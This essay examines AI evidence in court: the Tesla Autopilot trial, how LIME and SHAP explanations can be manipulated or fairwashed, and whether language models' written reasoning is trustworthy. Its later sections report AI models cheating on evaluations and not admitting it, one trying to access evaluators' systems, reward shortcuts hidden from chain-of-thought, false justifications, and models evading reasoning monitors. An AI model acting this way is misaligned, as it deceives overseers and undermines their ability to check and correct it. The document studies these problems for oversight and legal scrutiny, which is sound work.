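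A member of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the company's own copy of the data, but Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), a hostile account based on the trial transcripts, reports that Tesla produced the original file after the plaintiffs subpoenaed its server logs. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but had not hidden anything.

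The hacker turned the data into an annotated video for the jury. It showed that the car had detected a parked vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the vehicle. At 62 miles per hour, those distances left about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla argued that the video showed McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs argued that it showed the car had failed to warn him.

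The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have warned the driver and should not have let Autopilot run on a road outside its intended use, so nobody had to explain why the neural networks planned that path. Electrek reports that the car's map data marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, yet Autopilot stayed on. People at Tesla had decided how the car should respond to such a restriction, and jurors could judge that decision without understanding a neural network. A claim that Tesla had trained the network badly would have been a much better test of whether opacity protects a defendant.

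### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

It is uncertain how much the missing data contributed to the verdict. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". In its request for a new trial, Tesla called the dispute irrelevant but wrote about it at length. The plaintiffs also had strong arguments about Autopilot's design and marketing.

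Before this case, Tesla's approach had worked fairly well. The company had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases, and Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) describes the verdict as a departure from earlier cases in which Tesla had successfully blamed drivers. The plaintiffs had also been preparing for trial without the snapshot when they recovered the computers. One very large verdict can change the calculation for a company that concludes from this record that withholding data usually saves money. If withholding data gave each of the ten suits in the example even a 1 percent chance of an extra $243 million award, the expected cost would rise by about $24 million a year. Opacity saved at most $0.5 million in the table.

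Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company on 9 July, as did a coalition of business groups. The coalition objects to the size of the punitive award and to any duty to install non-standard safety features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending. If Tesla wins on either ground, the decision may not address the missing data.

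Electrek discusses a possible cap on punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. That would reduce the punitive award against Tesla to about $128 million, based on its $42.6 million in compensatory damages. Tesla has continued to settle other cases. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reports that it settled a suit over a death in a 2023 Autopilot crash, so no jury will hear the evidence in that case.

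### Penalties for lost or withheld evidence

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* asked for sanctions under Rule 37, the federal rule on failures in discovery. Judge Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it. Her conclusion was more cautious than Electrek's accusation that Tesla had lied.

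The penalty for permanently losing electronic data depends heavily on intent. Rule 37(e) applies if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve data it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit, and nobody can restore or replace them. The same court set out the penalties in *Reed v. Royal Caribbean Cruises Ltd* (2021), a dispute over missing body-camera footage. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order only what is necessary to cure that harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the data were unfavourable to that party, or may decide the case against it.

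Other parts of Rule 37 apply when a party fails to hand over evidence it still has. A judge can make that party pay the other side's costs or let the jury hear about the failure. If the party disobeys an order, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved or enter judgment against it. State courts have similar powers. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family in a Florida suit unrelated to AI has asked for case-ending sanctions, alleging that Tesla refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

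The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida notes that Rule 37(e) governs lost electronic data, while the Eleventh Circuit's case law governs lost physical evidence. If a company destroyed a crashed car's computer, a judge might therefore have to apply one test to the computer and another to the files on it.

Rule 37(e) does not penalise a company for never having recorded data. A developer that fears lawsuits could design its system to log very little, and a claimant would then have trouble showing that the developer had lost any evidence. Judges can sometimes intervene once a suit begins, as when the court in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs, including conversations that users had deleted. But a crash or a refused loan has usually happened before any judge is involved. Logging little is also a risk for the developer, because the missing logs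 might have cleared it. Tesla called the snapshot "an amazingly helpful piece of information" for its defence.

The hacker who found the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today. If he is right, future plaintiffs will depend more on the data Tesla gives them and on how firmly judges enforce requests for it.

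## Do explanations produced for a dispute show how the model reached its decision?

Explanations produced for a dispute often show part of how the model reached its decision, and the party that commissions the explanation can choose which part. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, give each input a share of the credit for an output. Both require choices with no single right answer, and a different choice can change the main reason given for the same decision. An opposing expert who can run the model may expose a misleading explanation, but most people who receive an explanation have no such expert.

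### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose Dana Reyes's lender uses a model that considers only two facts, whether an applicant has high debts and whether she has a short job history. It predicts these risks of default:

| | Long job history | Short job history |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 10% | 10% |
| High debts | 20% | 60% |

Reyes has high debts and a short job history, so the model estimates her risk at 60 percent and the lender refuses her. A short job history doesn't raise the risk by itself, but it adds 40 percentage points for someone with high debts. A real model has dozens of inputs, so the whole table would be too large to print, and people summarise it with a method such as LIME or SHAP.

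### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a simple imitation of the model that only has to work for cases like Reyes's. It takes five steps:

1. Make many copies of her application and change some details in each.
2. Run every copy through the model and record the predictions.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Find the simple weighted sum of the inputs that best fits those predictions.
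5. Report how much each input adds to the sum.

In symbols, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues set out in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*x′*) [*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*)]² + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *f* is the lender's model, *x′* is an altered copy, *π* is the weight for closeness and *Ω* is a penalty for using too many inputs.

With two yes-or-no inputs, only four versions of the application are possible. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives 30 points to debt and 20 to job history. If a copy with one change instead counts a quarter as much as Reyes's own application, and a copy with two changes a sixteenth, debt gets 42 points and job history 32. The points therefore depend partly on how quickly the analyst chooses to make the weights fall.

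The imitation is also slightly inaccurate. With 30 points for debt and 20 for job history, its predictions differ from the model's by 10 points in all four cases, because adding fixed points can't represent two problems that do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects.

### How SHAP works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between Reyes's prediction and the average prediction for some comparison group. SHAP starts with the group, swaps in Reyes's details one at a time and records how much the prediction moves at each step. The order matters, so it averages over all of them:

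*credit for an input* = average over all orders of (*prediction after swapping it in* − *prediction before*)

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) lists three properties that only Shapley values satisfy together: the credits assigned to the inputs add up to the prediction, an absent input gets no credit, and an input that comes to matter more never gets less credit. These properties make a SHAP chart an impressive exhibit, but the Shapley values are unique only after someone has chosen the comparison group.

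### Two correct main reasons

The first comparison is between Reyes and people who have neither problem, whose risk is 10 percent. If SHAP swaps in her debts first, the risk rises to 20 percent, and adding her job history raises it to 60 percent. Debt gets 10 points in this order and job history gets 40. In the opposite order, job history adds nothing and debt adds 50 points. Averaged over the two orders, debt gets 30 points and job history gets 20.

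Reyes could instead be compared with a pool in which 90 percent of people have high debts only and 10 percent have neither problem. The pool's average risk is 19 percent (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10). Giving everyone in it her short job history would add 36 points, and giving them her high debts would then add 5, bringing the average to 60 percent. In the reverse order, the debts would add 1 point and the job history 40. Averaged over the two orders, job history gets 38 points and debt gets 3.

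| What someone might ask about Reyes | Debt | Job history |
|---|---|---|
| Why is her risk higher than that of people with neither problem? | 30 | 20 |
| Why is her risk higher than the pool's average? | 3 | 38 |
| How far would her risk fall if only this had been different? | 50 | 40 |

Both SHAP results add up correctly, to 50 points above the first group and 41 points above the second. The lender's notice cited a short employment record, which the comparison with the second group supports. The lender could have cited debt just as accurately by using the comparison with the first group.

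The last row of the table compares predictions directly, without averaging. If Reyes had low debts, her predicted risk would be 10 percent instead of 60. So an input can get only 3 points of credit even though changing it would have reversed the decision.

This matters more when the input could embarrass the lender. If the input were rent records instead of debt, and the lender feared that they stood in for race, it could compare Reyes with a pool in which most people have the same kind of rent record. The chart would then make rent look almost irrelevant, even though every number on it would be correct.

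### Is there a right comparison group?

US law doesn't always determine which comparison an explanation should use, since the official commentary on credit notices accepts more than one for choosing reason codes. There is often no clear statistical choice either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the average or the median can fundamentally change how much of a decision is attributed to each input.

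The choice of comparison population can even change whether an explanation shows an input as raising or lowering a person's score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that scores people as *x*₁ − *x*₂², and a person whose *x*₂ is 4. If *x*₂ is spread evenly from 2 to 5 in the comparison population, the explanation shows it as lowering this person's score by 3 points. If the range is 2 to 8, the explanation shows it as raising the score by 12 points. In both cases, increasing *x*₂ would lower the score, so anyone who increased it because of the second explanation would do worse.

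According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), confusing attribution with causation is a major source of misinterpretation when decisions have serious consequences. A causal explanation describes what would happen to the prediction if someone changed an input, and most attribution methods provide one only under assumptions that analysts rarely state. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought a legal explanation should be causal, so the last row of the table is closer to what they wanted than either SHAP result.

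A court could remove much of the ambiguity by deciding which question the claim raises. If Reyes says the lender treated her worse than applicants it accepted, those applicants are a sensible comparison group. If she says the stated reason made no difference, the court needs to know what the outcome would have been without that reason.

### The case against post-hoc explanations in disputes

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute between a bank and an applicant it has refused. Engineers want the most informative explanation they can get, but a bank that expects the applicant to use the explanation against it would prefer one that nobody can contest.

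An explanation helps an applicant contest a bank's decision only if the explanation is true. But some researchers argue that there is no single true reason for a complex model's decision, only different ways to summarise what the model did. The bank can therefore pick a convenient summary without lying, and an examiner cannot prove the choice wrong because there is no correct explanation to compare it with. The bank can influence the explanation by changing the explanation method, its settings, the model itself or the reference data.

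Bordt and colleagues ran experiments on all of these except the settings, mostly with public datasets:

- They applied four explanation methods to one person's income prediction. One version of SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while a method called DiCE gave the most to capital gains.
- They looked for changes that would have reversed a credit decision, and found more than 100 different answers for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another with similar accuracy.
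- They trained two models on diabetes records that agreed on 94 percent of predictions. The SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both.
- They built a small artificial dataset with two groups of people. Switching the reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all the credit from one input to the other.

In another experiment, they trained one model to recognise breast cancer with 96 percent accuracy and a second on random labels. The SHAP charts for the two were hard to tell apart. This is a good reason not to treat a sensible-looking chart as evidence that a model works. It is weaker evidence that the charts misrepresented the models, since SHAP credits the inputs a model uses, and a useless model may use them in a similar pattern.

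The claim that no true reason exists also seems too strong. The table of four risks fully describes the small loan model, and the two SHAP results are correct answers to different questions about it. Bordt and colleagues do show that a party can exploit a question that nobody has specified precisely. Their legal analysis concerns European transparency rules, under which the person receiving the explanation may never see the model. An American plaintiff can sometimes get access to the model, and Bordt and colleagues agree that an examiner with access can do much better than rely on explanations.

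### Disagreement between methods and between runs

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and towards approval in another.

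Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods. On a neural network that predicted reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was much better in one test on photographs, where LIME and SHAP mostly highlighted the same regions. In a separate online study, the researchers asked people who worked with explanation methods which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

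*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for tabular data, found that none was best in all conditions and warned against choosing one by reputation. An expert witness who prefers SHAP because it is popular would be doing this. The paper also mentions the use of plausible but inaccurate explanations to contest adverse decisions, so plaintiffs as well as defendants could rely on misleading explanations.

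SHAP can give different explanations for the same decision. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to check, so most versions of SHAP estimate the answer from a random sample of the background data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran the calculation for the same model and applicant. In one example, the first run attributed a refusal mainly to the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The second listed none of these and instead gave savings, the current account and credit history.

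The tests used samples of 100 people, the size used in SHAP's own tutorials. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top reason differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32 percent. The top reason was far more stable on two smaller datasets, where the same reason ranked first in about 96 percent of runs. High confidence in a prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation.

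The total change in the numbers was usually small. But when several inputs have nearly equal credit, a tiny change can reorder them, and a notice that lists only the top few reasons doesn't show how close they were. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the results of many runs. A popular shortcut that replaces the background data with a few typical cases makes the results more consistent across runs, but they often differ from those the full data give.

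A lender that uses decision trees can avoid most of the random variation in its explanations by calculating them exactly, but it still has to choose what to compare the applicant with.

### A racist model that looked harmless

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could build a model to deceive the explanation method. They exploited the altered copies of a person's data that LIME and SHAP create, which often don't resemble any real person's data. A copy might combine one defendant's age with another's criminal record.

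The model has three parts. A biased component decides real cases purely by race or sex. A harmless component, which uses an input unrelated to either, takes over when the model is tested with altered copies of real records. A detector trained on both real records and altered copies chooses between the two components.

| Data (hidden basis for decisions) | LIME explanations fooled | SHAP explanations fooled | Decisions unchanged in the model built to fool SHAP |
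|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (race) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Local crime rates (racial make-up) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Credit (sex) | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Models altered to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased model in every test case. SHAP was harder to fool, and doing so changed between 9 and 25 percent of the decisions. SHAP also detected the bias in models built to fool LIME, so an opponent should at least ask for explanations from both methods.

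Slack and colleagues built these models to prove that the trick was possible, and did not look for any that a company had deployed. A company that used one in the United States would be taking a large risk, because an opponent who found the detector in the code would have very strong evidence that the company meant to discriminate. Choosing a convenient comparison group is much safer because it may never look like misconduct.

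### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, studied a way to deceive people about a model without changing the model. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. Their program, LaundryML, takes an unfair opaque model and generates many short lists of rules that imitate it. It favours lists that look fairer than the original, and a company can then present whichever it prefers as the explanation.

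In the LaundryML experiments, a "suing group" demands an explanation of the decisions about its members. In census data, an opaque model predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 13 percentage points in the suing group. LaundryML found a list of rules that matched the model on 90.8 percent of the group but had a gap of only 5.8 points. In data on reoffending, its rules had a gap of 8 points between racial groups, compared with the model's 17, but matched only 74.8 percent of the model's predictions.

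Individual claims were easier to answer because the program had to match the model's decision about only one person while looking fair among people similar to her. It did this for all 2,634 women the team tested in the census data, each time with rules that produced no gap between similar men and women. A single plaintiff like Reyes therefore has more reason to distrust a neat explanation of her own case than a large class has to distrust a general one.

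An opposing expert can reasonably attack the explanation for a group by examining the people for whom it disagrees with the model. Rules that match the model on 74.8 percent of people disagree with it on about a quarter, and the expert can list those people and check whether they belong mostly to one race. But any imperfect imitation makes some mistakes, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that a difference between groups suggests fairwashing without proving it.

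Adding new plaintiffs may not expose the problem either. The 2019 experiments suggested that a fairwashed explanation worked slightly less well for people outside the suing group. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such explanations could also rationalise later unfair decisions, and even the decisions of other models.

A company can also hide discrimination by choosing which statements to make about what would have changed the result. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that prefers one demographic group. The bank tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if her income were doubled, but omits that she would also have got it if she belonged to the preferred group. The statement about income may be true, so checking it against the model would not reveal the discrimination.

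### What newer work has repaired

In 2025, Chauhan and colleagues repeated Slack and colleagues' experiment on the reoffending data and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each input's LIME value by its SHAP value, since the two methods fail in different conditions. The combination kept detecting the bias until the model's detector became fairly good at recognising altered copies, and then failed more gradually than LIME. But they tested it only against detectors built to fool LIME or SHAP separately. A developer who knew an examiner would combine the two methods could train a detector to fool the combination.

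Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, had more success by avoiding altered copies. Their test, AXE, finds real people who resemble the applicant on the inputs that an explanation lists as important. The explanation scores well if the model's decisions about those people predict its decision about the applicant.

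On ten deceptive models of the kind Slack and colleagues had built, the AXE test scored the true explanation above the false one every time. For one credit model that secretly used applicants' sex, the true explanation scored 1.00 and the false one 0.68. Two older tests, which change inputs and watch the output, failed in half of their comparisons because the models were designed to defeat that kind of test.

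This is an improvement, but each deceptive model decided real cases by a single trait, which made it easier to detect. Reyes's claim would be harder to test. If rent records track race closely, people who resemble her on either one will tend to get the same decision, so an explanation citing rent records and one citing race could both score well. A court would find it hard to tell from AXE which of the two the model used, and could not learn from it why the lender included rent records.

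According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers have proved that fairwashing is possible even when everyone can see a model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

Another result supports testing for bias directly. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tried to remove bias from a model that classifies European human rights cases. Their intervention made the model's SHAP explanations less faithful but did not reduce the differences between demographic groups. A lawyer who saw only that the explanations had changed could not have told whether the model had become fairer.

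### What an opposing lawyer can expose

A courtroom gives the party receiving an explanation something that Bordt and colleagues' refused applicant usually lacks, which is a chance to question whoever produced it. Reyes's lawyer could ask the lender's expert:

- Whom did you compare Ms Reyes with, and who chose that group?
- What is the main reason if you compare her with people who have neither problem?
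- How many methods did you try, and how many times did you run this one?
- For which applicants does your simplified explanation get the model's decision wrong?

In the loan example, an honest answer to the second question would be that debt goes from 3 points to 30 and becomes the main reason. Jurors could see from this answer that the expert's conclusion depended on a choice, even if they didn't understand Shapley values.

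Reyes's own expert can go further by running the model. Four queries would reveal the whole table of risks and show that low debts would have cut Reyes's risk to 10 percent. Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner with this much access should ignore the other side's explanation and test the model herself. The examiner could use her own data to measure whether it refuses one group more often or makes more mistakes about that group. They add that it is not yet clear how many legal questions such tests can answer.

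A model like Slack and colleagues' would give unbiased answers whenever the expert's change to one detail of an application produced an unrealistic record, so she should also run real past applications and compare the model's answers with the decisions the lender recorded. If the model treats real and altered records very differently, she has a reason to ask for the code, where a reviewer might find the detector that distinguishes them.

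Judges are another check, and the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) calls them gatekeepers for expert testimony. An expert who cannot justify the comparison group may fail under Rule 702, much as the patent expert in *Jackson v. Nuvasive* failed because he did not justify his weights.

Cross-examination may not reveal how many explanation methods a party tried. Federal rules generally protect an expert's draft reports and the work of non-testifying consultants from disclosure to the other side. A lender could hire a consultant to try ten methods, then ask its trial expert to run only the one that worked best. The trial expert could truthfully say that he had tried no others. Reyes's expert can still try the other nine herself if she has the model.

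She also has to persuade the jury. In the mock-jury research on fingerprints, a rebuttal about the particular print worked better than a general warning about errors. If the same holds here, telling jurors that SHAP is unreliable will achieve less than showing them that the reason SHAP gives for this refusal changes with the comparison group. Without that demonstration, jurors who see a correct chart from each expert might choose between them based on which witness they like more.

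### Access, money and a contested case

These checks require access to a working model, or at least to its answers on cases the opponent chooses. Hunter Anderson's lawyers had such access to TrueAllele, but the patients suing UnitedHealth did not get the data or code behind nH Predict. Reyes would have a better argument for access than they did, because her claim depends on whether the model's stated reason was true. But even good access may not be enough, as when the Houston teachers' expert could not reproduce their scores.

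Generating explanations takes little computing time. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 credit predictions in about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. At that speed, an expert could rerun Reyes's explanation 100 times in less than twenty minutes. Most of the cost pays for the expert's time, plus the lawyers' time if the lender fights over access. Bordt and colleagues expect that examining a system built by a large team would take considerable staff and resources, and might be impossible in practice.

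An expert's bill could easily exceed the damages Reyes could win over a false credit notice. Joining with other applicants would spread the cost. It would also make fairwashing harder, because the lender's explanation would have to fit many decisions at once.

Finally, someone has to contest the explanation. Lawyers can do this before trial, when they question experts under oath and at hearings on whether to admit their evidence. But most American civil cases end without a trial, often through a settlement that leaves the explanation untested. In criminal cases, a defendant may plead guilty before anyone contests the explanation, as Anderson did. Most people who receive a credit notice never sue.

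There is no good count of how often access, money and a contested case come together. The disputes over DNA software suggest this combination is uncommon even when a defendant's freedom is at stake. The public defenders Jin and Salehi interviewed had trouble finding experts at all. Cross-examination is therefore a much better safeguard in a large class action than for one person refused a $20,000 loan.

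A lender could make its explanations more credible with little effort by fixing and recording the method, the comparison group and the number of runs before it refuses anyone. It could not then adjust those settings to suit a particular dispute. The settings might still favour the lender in general, but an opponent would have only one set to challenge, and a judge could apply a ruling on them to every applicant who received the same kind of notice.

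## Can a language model's account of its own reasoning serve as evidence?

A language model's account of its own reasoning can help a court if someone has checked it against the model's behaviour, but on its own it is weak evidence of why the model gave an answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, explain their answers in ordinary prose, which jurors can follow much more easily than source code or a SHAP chart. But a clear explanation can leave out what determined the answer. By late 2026, researchers were finding that the newest models' written reasoning revealed less than that of earlier ones.

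### The judge who questioned Copilot

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case, Owen Weber claimed that his aunt Susan, who managed a trust for him, should have sold the trust's property on Cat Island in the Bahamas years earlier. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 from a sale would have earned in an index fund, and cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on a language model. At the hearing, Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, or say what sources it had used or how it arrived at an answer.

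Judge Jonathan Schopf himself asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. It returned $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers were within about 0.3 percent of each other, but Schopf thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. Identical answers would also have been weak evidence of reliability, since Copilot could have made the same mistake on all three computers. A spreadsheet would have been better evidence because the other side could have checked every year's return.

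Schopf then asked Copilot "are you reliable", and it answered "You bet" and advised checking with experts on critical issues. When he asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, it replied that experts should verify them first. ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* contrasts this reply with the confidence of the expert who had used Copilot.

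Schopf inferred from these replies that Copilot's developers recognised the need for a trained person to check its work. That is probably true, but the replies are poor support for it. Copilot generated them in the same way as any other text, and neither "You bet" nor the advice to consult an expert measured its error rate. Nobody should have relied on a reply that its calculations were fit for court, either. The three runs were much better evidence because they tested what Copilot did.

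Schopf had already rejected Ranson's figures for other reasons, including a start date more than three years before the trust owned the property, so Copilot did not decide the case. But he also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a Frye hearing. This is stricter than proposed Rule 707's approach to AI evidence that an expert presents. He contrasted Ranson's testimony with *Wakefield*, where experts had explained TrueAllele's mathematics at a full hearing.

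A model's answers about its own conduct can be misleading. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not acknowledge it when asked. AISI used a monitoring program to find the cheating and warns that it may have missed some. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A security alert revealed the attempt, so detecting it did not depend on the model's own account.

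### Chain of thought and the planted hint

Copilot described itself after the event. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text researchers call a chain of thought. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares it to showing one's working. A lawyer might treat it like a note that a loan officer made while deciding, which is usually more credible than an explanation written for trial.

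The comparison is partly fair because a model uses its own earlier words as input when it continues, so the written reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a SHAP chart that an expert produces a year later. But the model also does a great deal of unwritten calculation between one word and the next, so the text may be one cause of the answer and leave out the others.

Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint:

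1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Read the reasoning for those questions and count how often it mentions the hint.

*faithfulness score* = *switches that mention the hint* / *all switches to the hinted answer*

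If a model switches its answer to C on 100 questions and mentions the professor on 25 of them, its account of its reasoning on the other 75 leaves out something that apparently changed the answer.

In Anthropic's experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Some hints were more awkward to mention, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned that hint 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent.

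Anthropic also trained models on tasks where they could earn a reward for wrong answers by using a planted shortcut. The models learned to use the shortcut in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the tests they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. Some instead wrote false justifications for the wrong answer. A juror reading one of these justifications would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the shortcut.

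Newer models have replaced the ones Anthropic tested, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful, but it is better at proving that reasoning is unfaithful than that it is faithful, because a model that mentions every planted hint might still omit an influence that wasn't tested.

### Trying the test on a lender

Suppose Dana Reyes's lender had used a language model whose written reasoning cited her short employment record. Her expert could take 200 past applications and change only the applicant's name, to one that suggests a different race. Say the decision changes in 30 cases and the reasoning never mentions the name.

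Some of the 30 changes may be due to chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can reach different decisions on the same application. The expert should also run the 200 applications twice without changing anything. If 18 decisions differ anyway, the name accounts for only about 12 of the 30 changes, and nobody can tell which 12. The direction of the changes would help separate bias from chance, since bias should push decisions mostly one way, while chance should turn approvals into refusals about as often as the reverse.

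To test Reyes's claim, the expert could run her application 100 times under each name. If the model rejected it 90 times under her name and 60 times under the other, with job history as the stated reason every time, jurors could see that the stated reason was incomplete. The test works only if the lender kept the version of the model that rejected her application, along with its settings and instructions.

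### The position in late 2026

Safety researchers have relied on models' written reasoning for purposes similar to a litigator's. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) counts investigating incidents after they occur as part of overseeing AI, along with audits and live monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in systems that read a model's reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way might be fragile.

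In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their written reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring them, and that longer reasoning was harder to control. This was fairly reassuring, because a model that struggles to control its written reasoning cannot easily keep something out of it.

By December that reassurance was much weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

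One of these properties is the model's need to write out its reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, gives the institute's figures for mathematics problems solved without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. A credit decision is a different task, but a model that can do this much without writing may well decide to refuse credit before it starts writing its reasons.

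Recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving named content out of their reasoning when told to. This is still hard for them when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words, but the reasons for refusing a loan might take only 300. The institute tested models that were explicitly told to omit something, and gave no data on how often this happens in ordinary use. A plaintiff's lawyer should therefore ask in discovery for the instructions the lender gave its model. If the lender told the model never to mention an applicant's neighbourhood, the absence of neighbourhoods from its reasoning would be very weak evidence that they played no part in the decision, and the instruction itself might matter to a jury.

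OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The study examined how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write, which OpenAI calls imperfect proxies for monitorability. Better pretraining and some design changes improved reasoning without writing, while later reinforcement learning could increase control over what models write. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, already reports that the model's reasoning contains less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" than that of earlier models.

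AISI still considers monitoring useful, and written reasoning also keeps some value as evidence, though far more for a plaintiff than for a defendant. If a lender's model wrote that it was refusing Reyes because of the racial make-up of her street, the lender would have a lot to explain. If the model wrote only about her employment record, that would be weak evidence that race played no part.

### Google's accidental penalty

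Training can also make a model's written reasoning look better without improving the model's conduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good score in a way the developers did not intend, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

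| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that nobody could find by reading the reasoning had roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

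A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell when a penalty could affect that reasoning. They stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where it could not, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

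Cheng also points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is very good at controlling its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. A company may have stored a year of the model's reasoning before anyone could tell how reliable the text was as evidence.

### Could discovery make written reasoning less honest?

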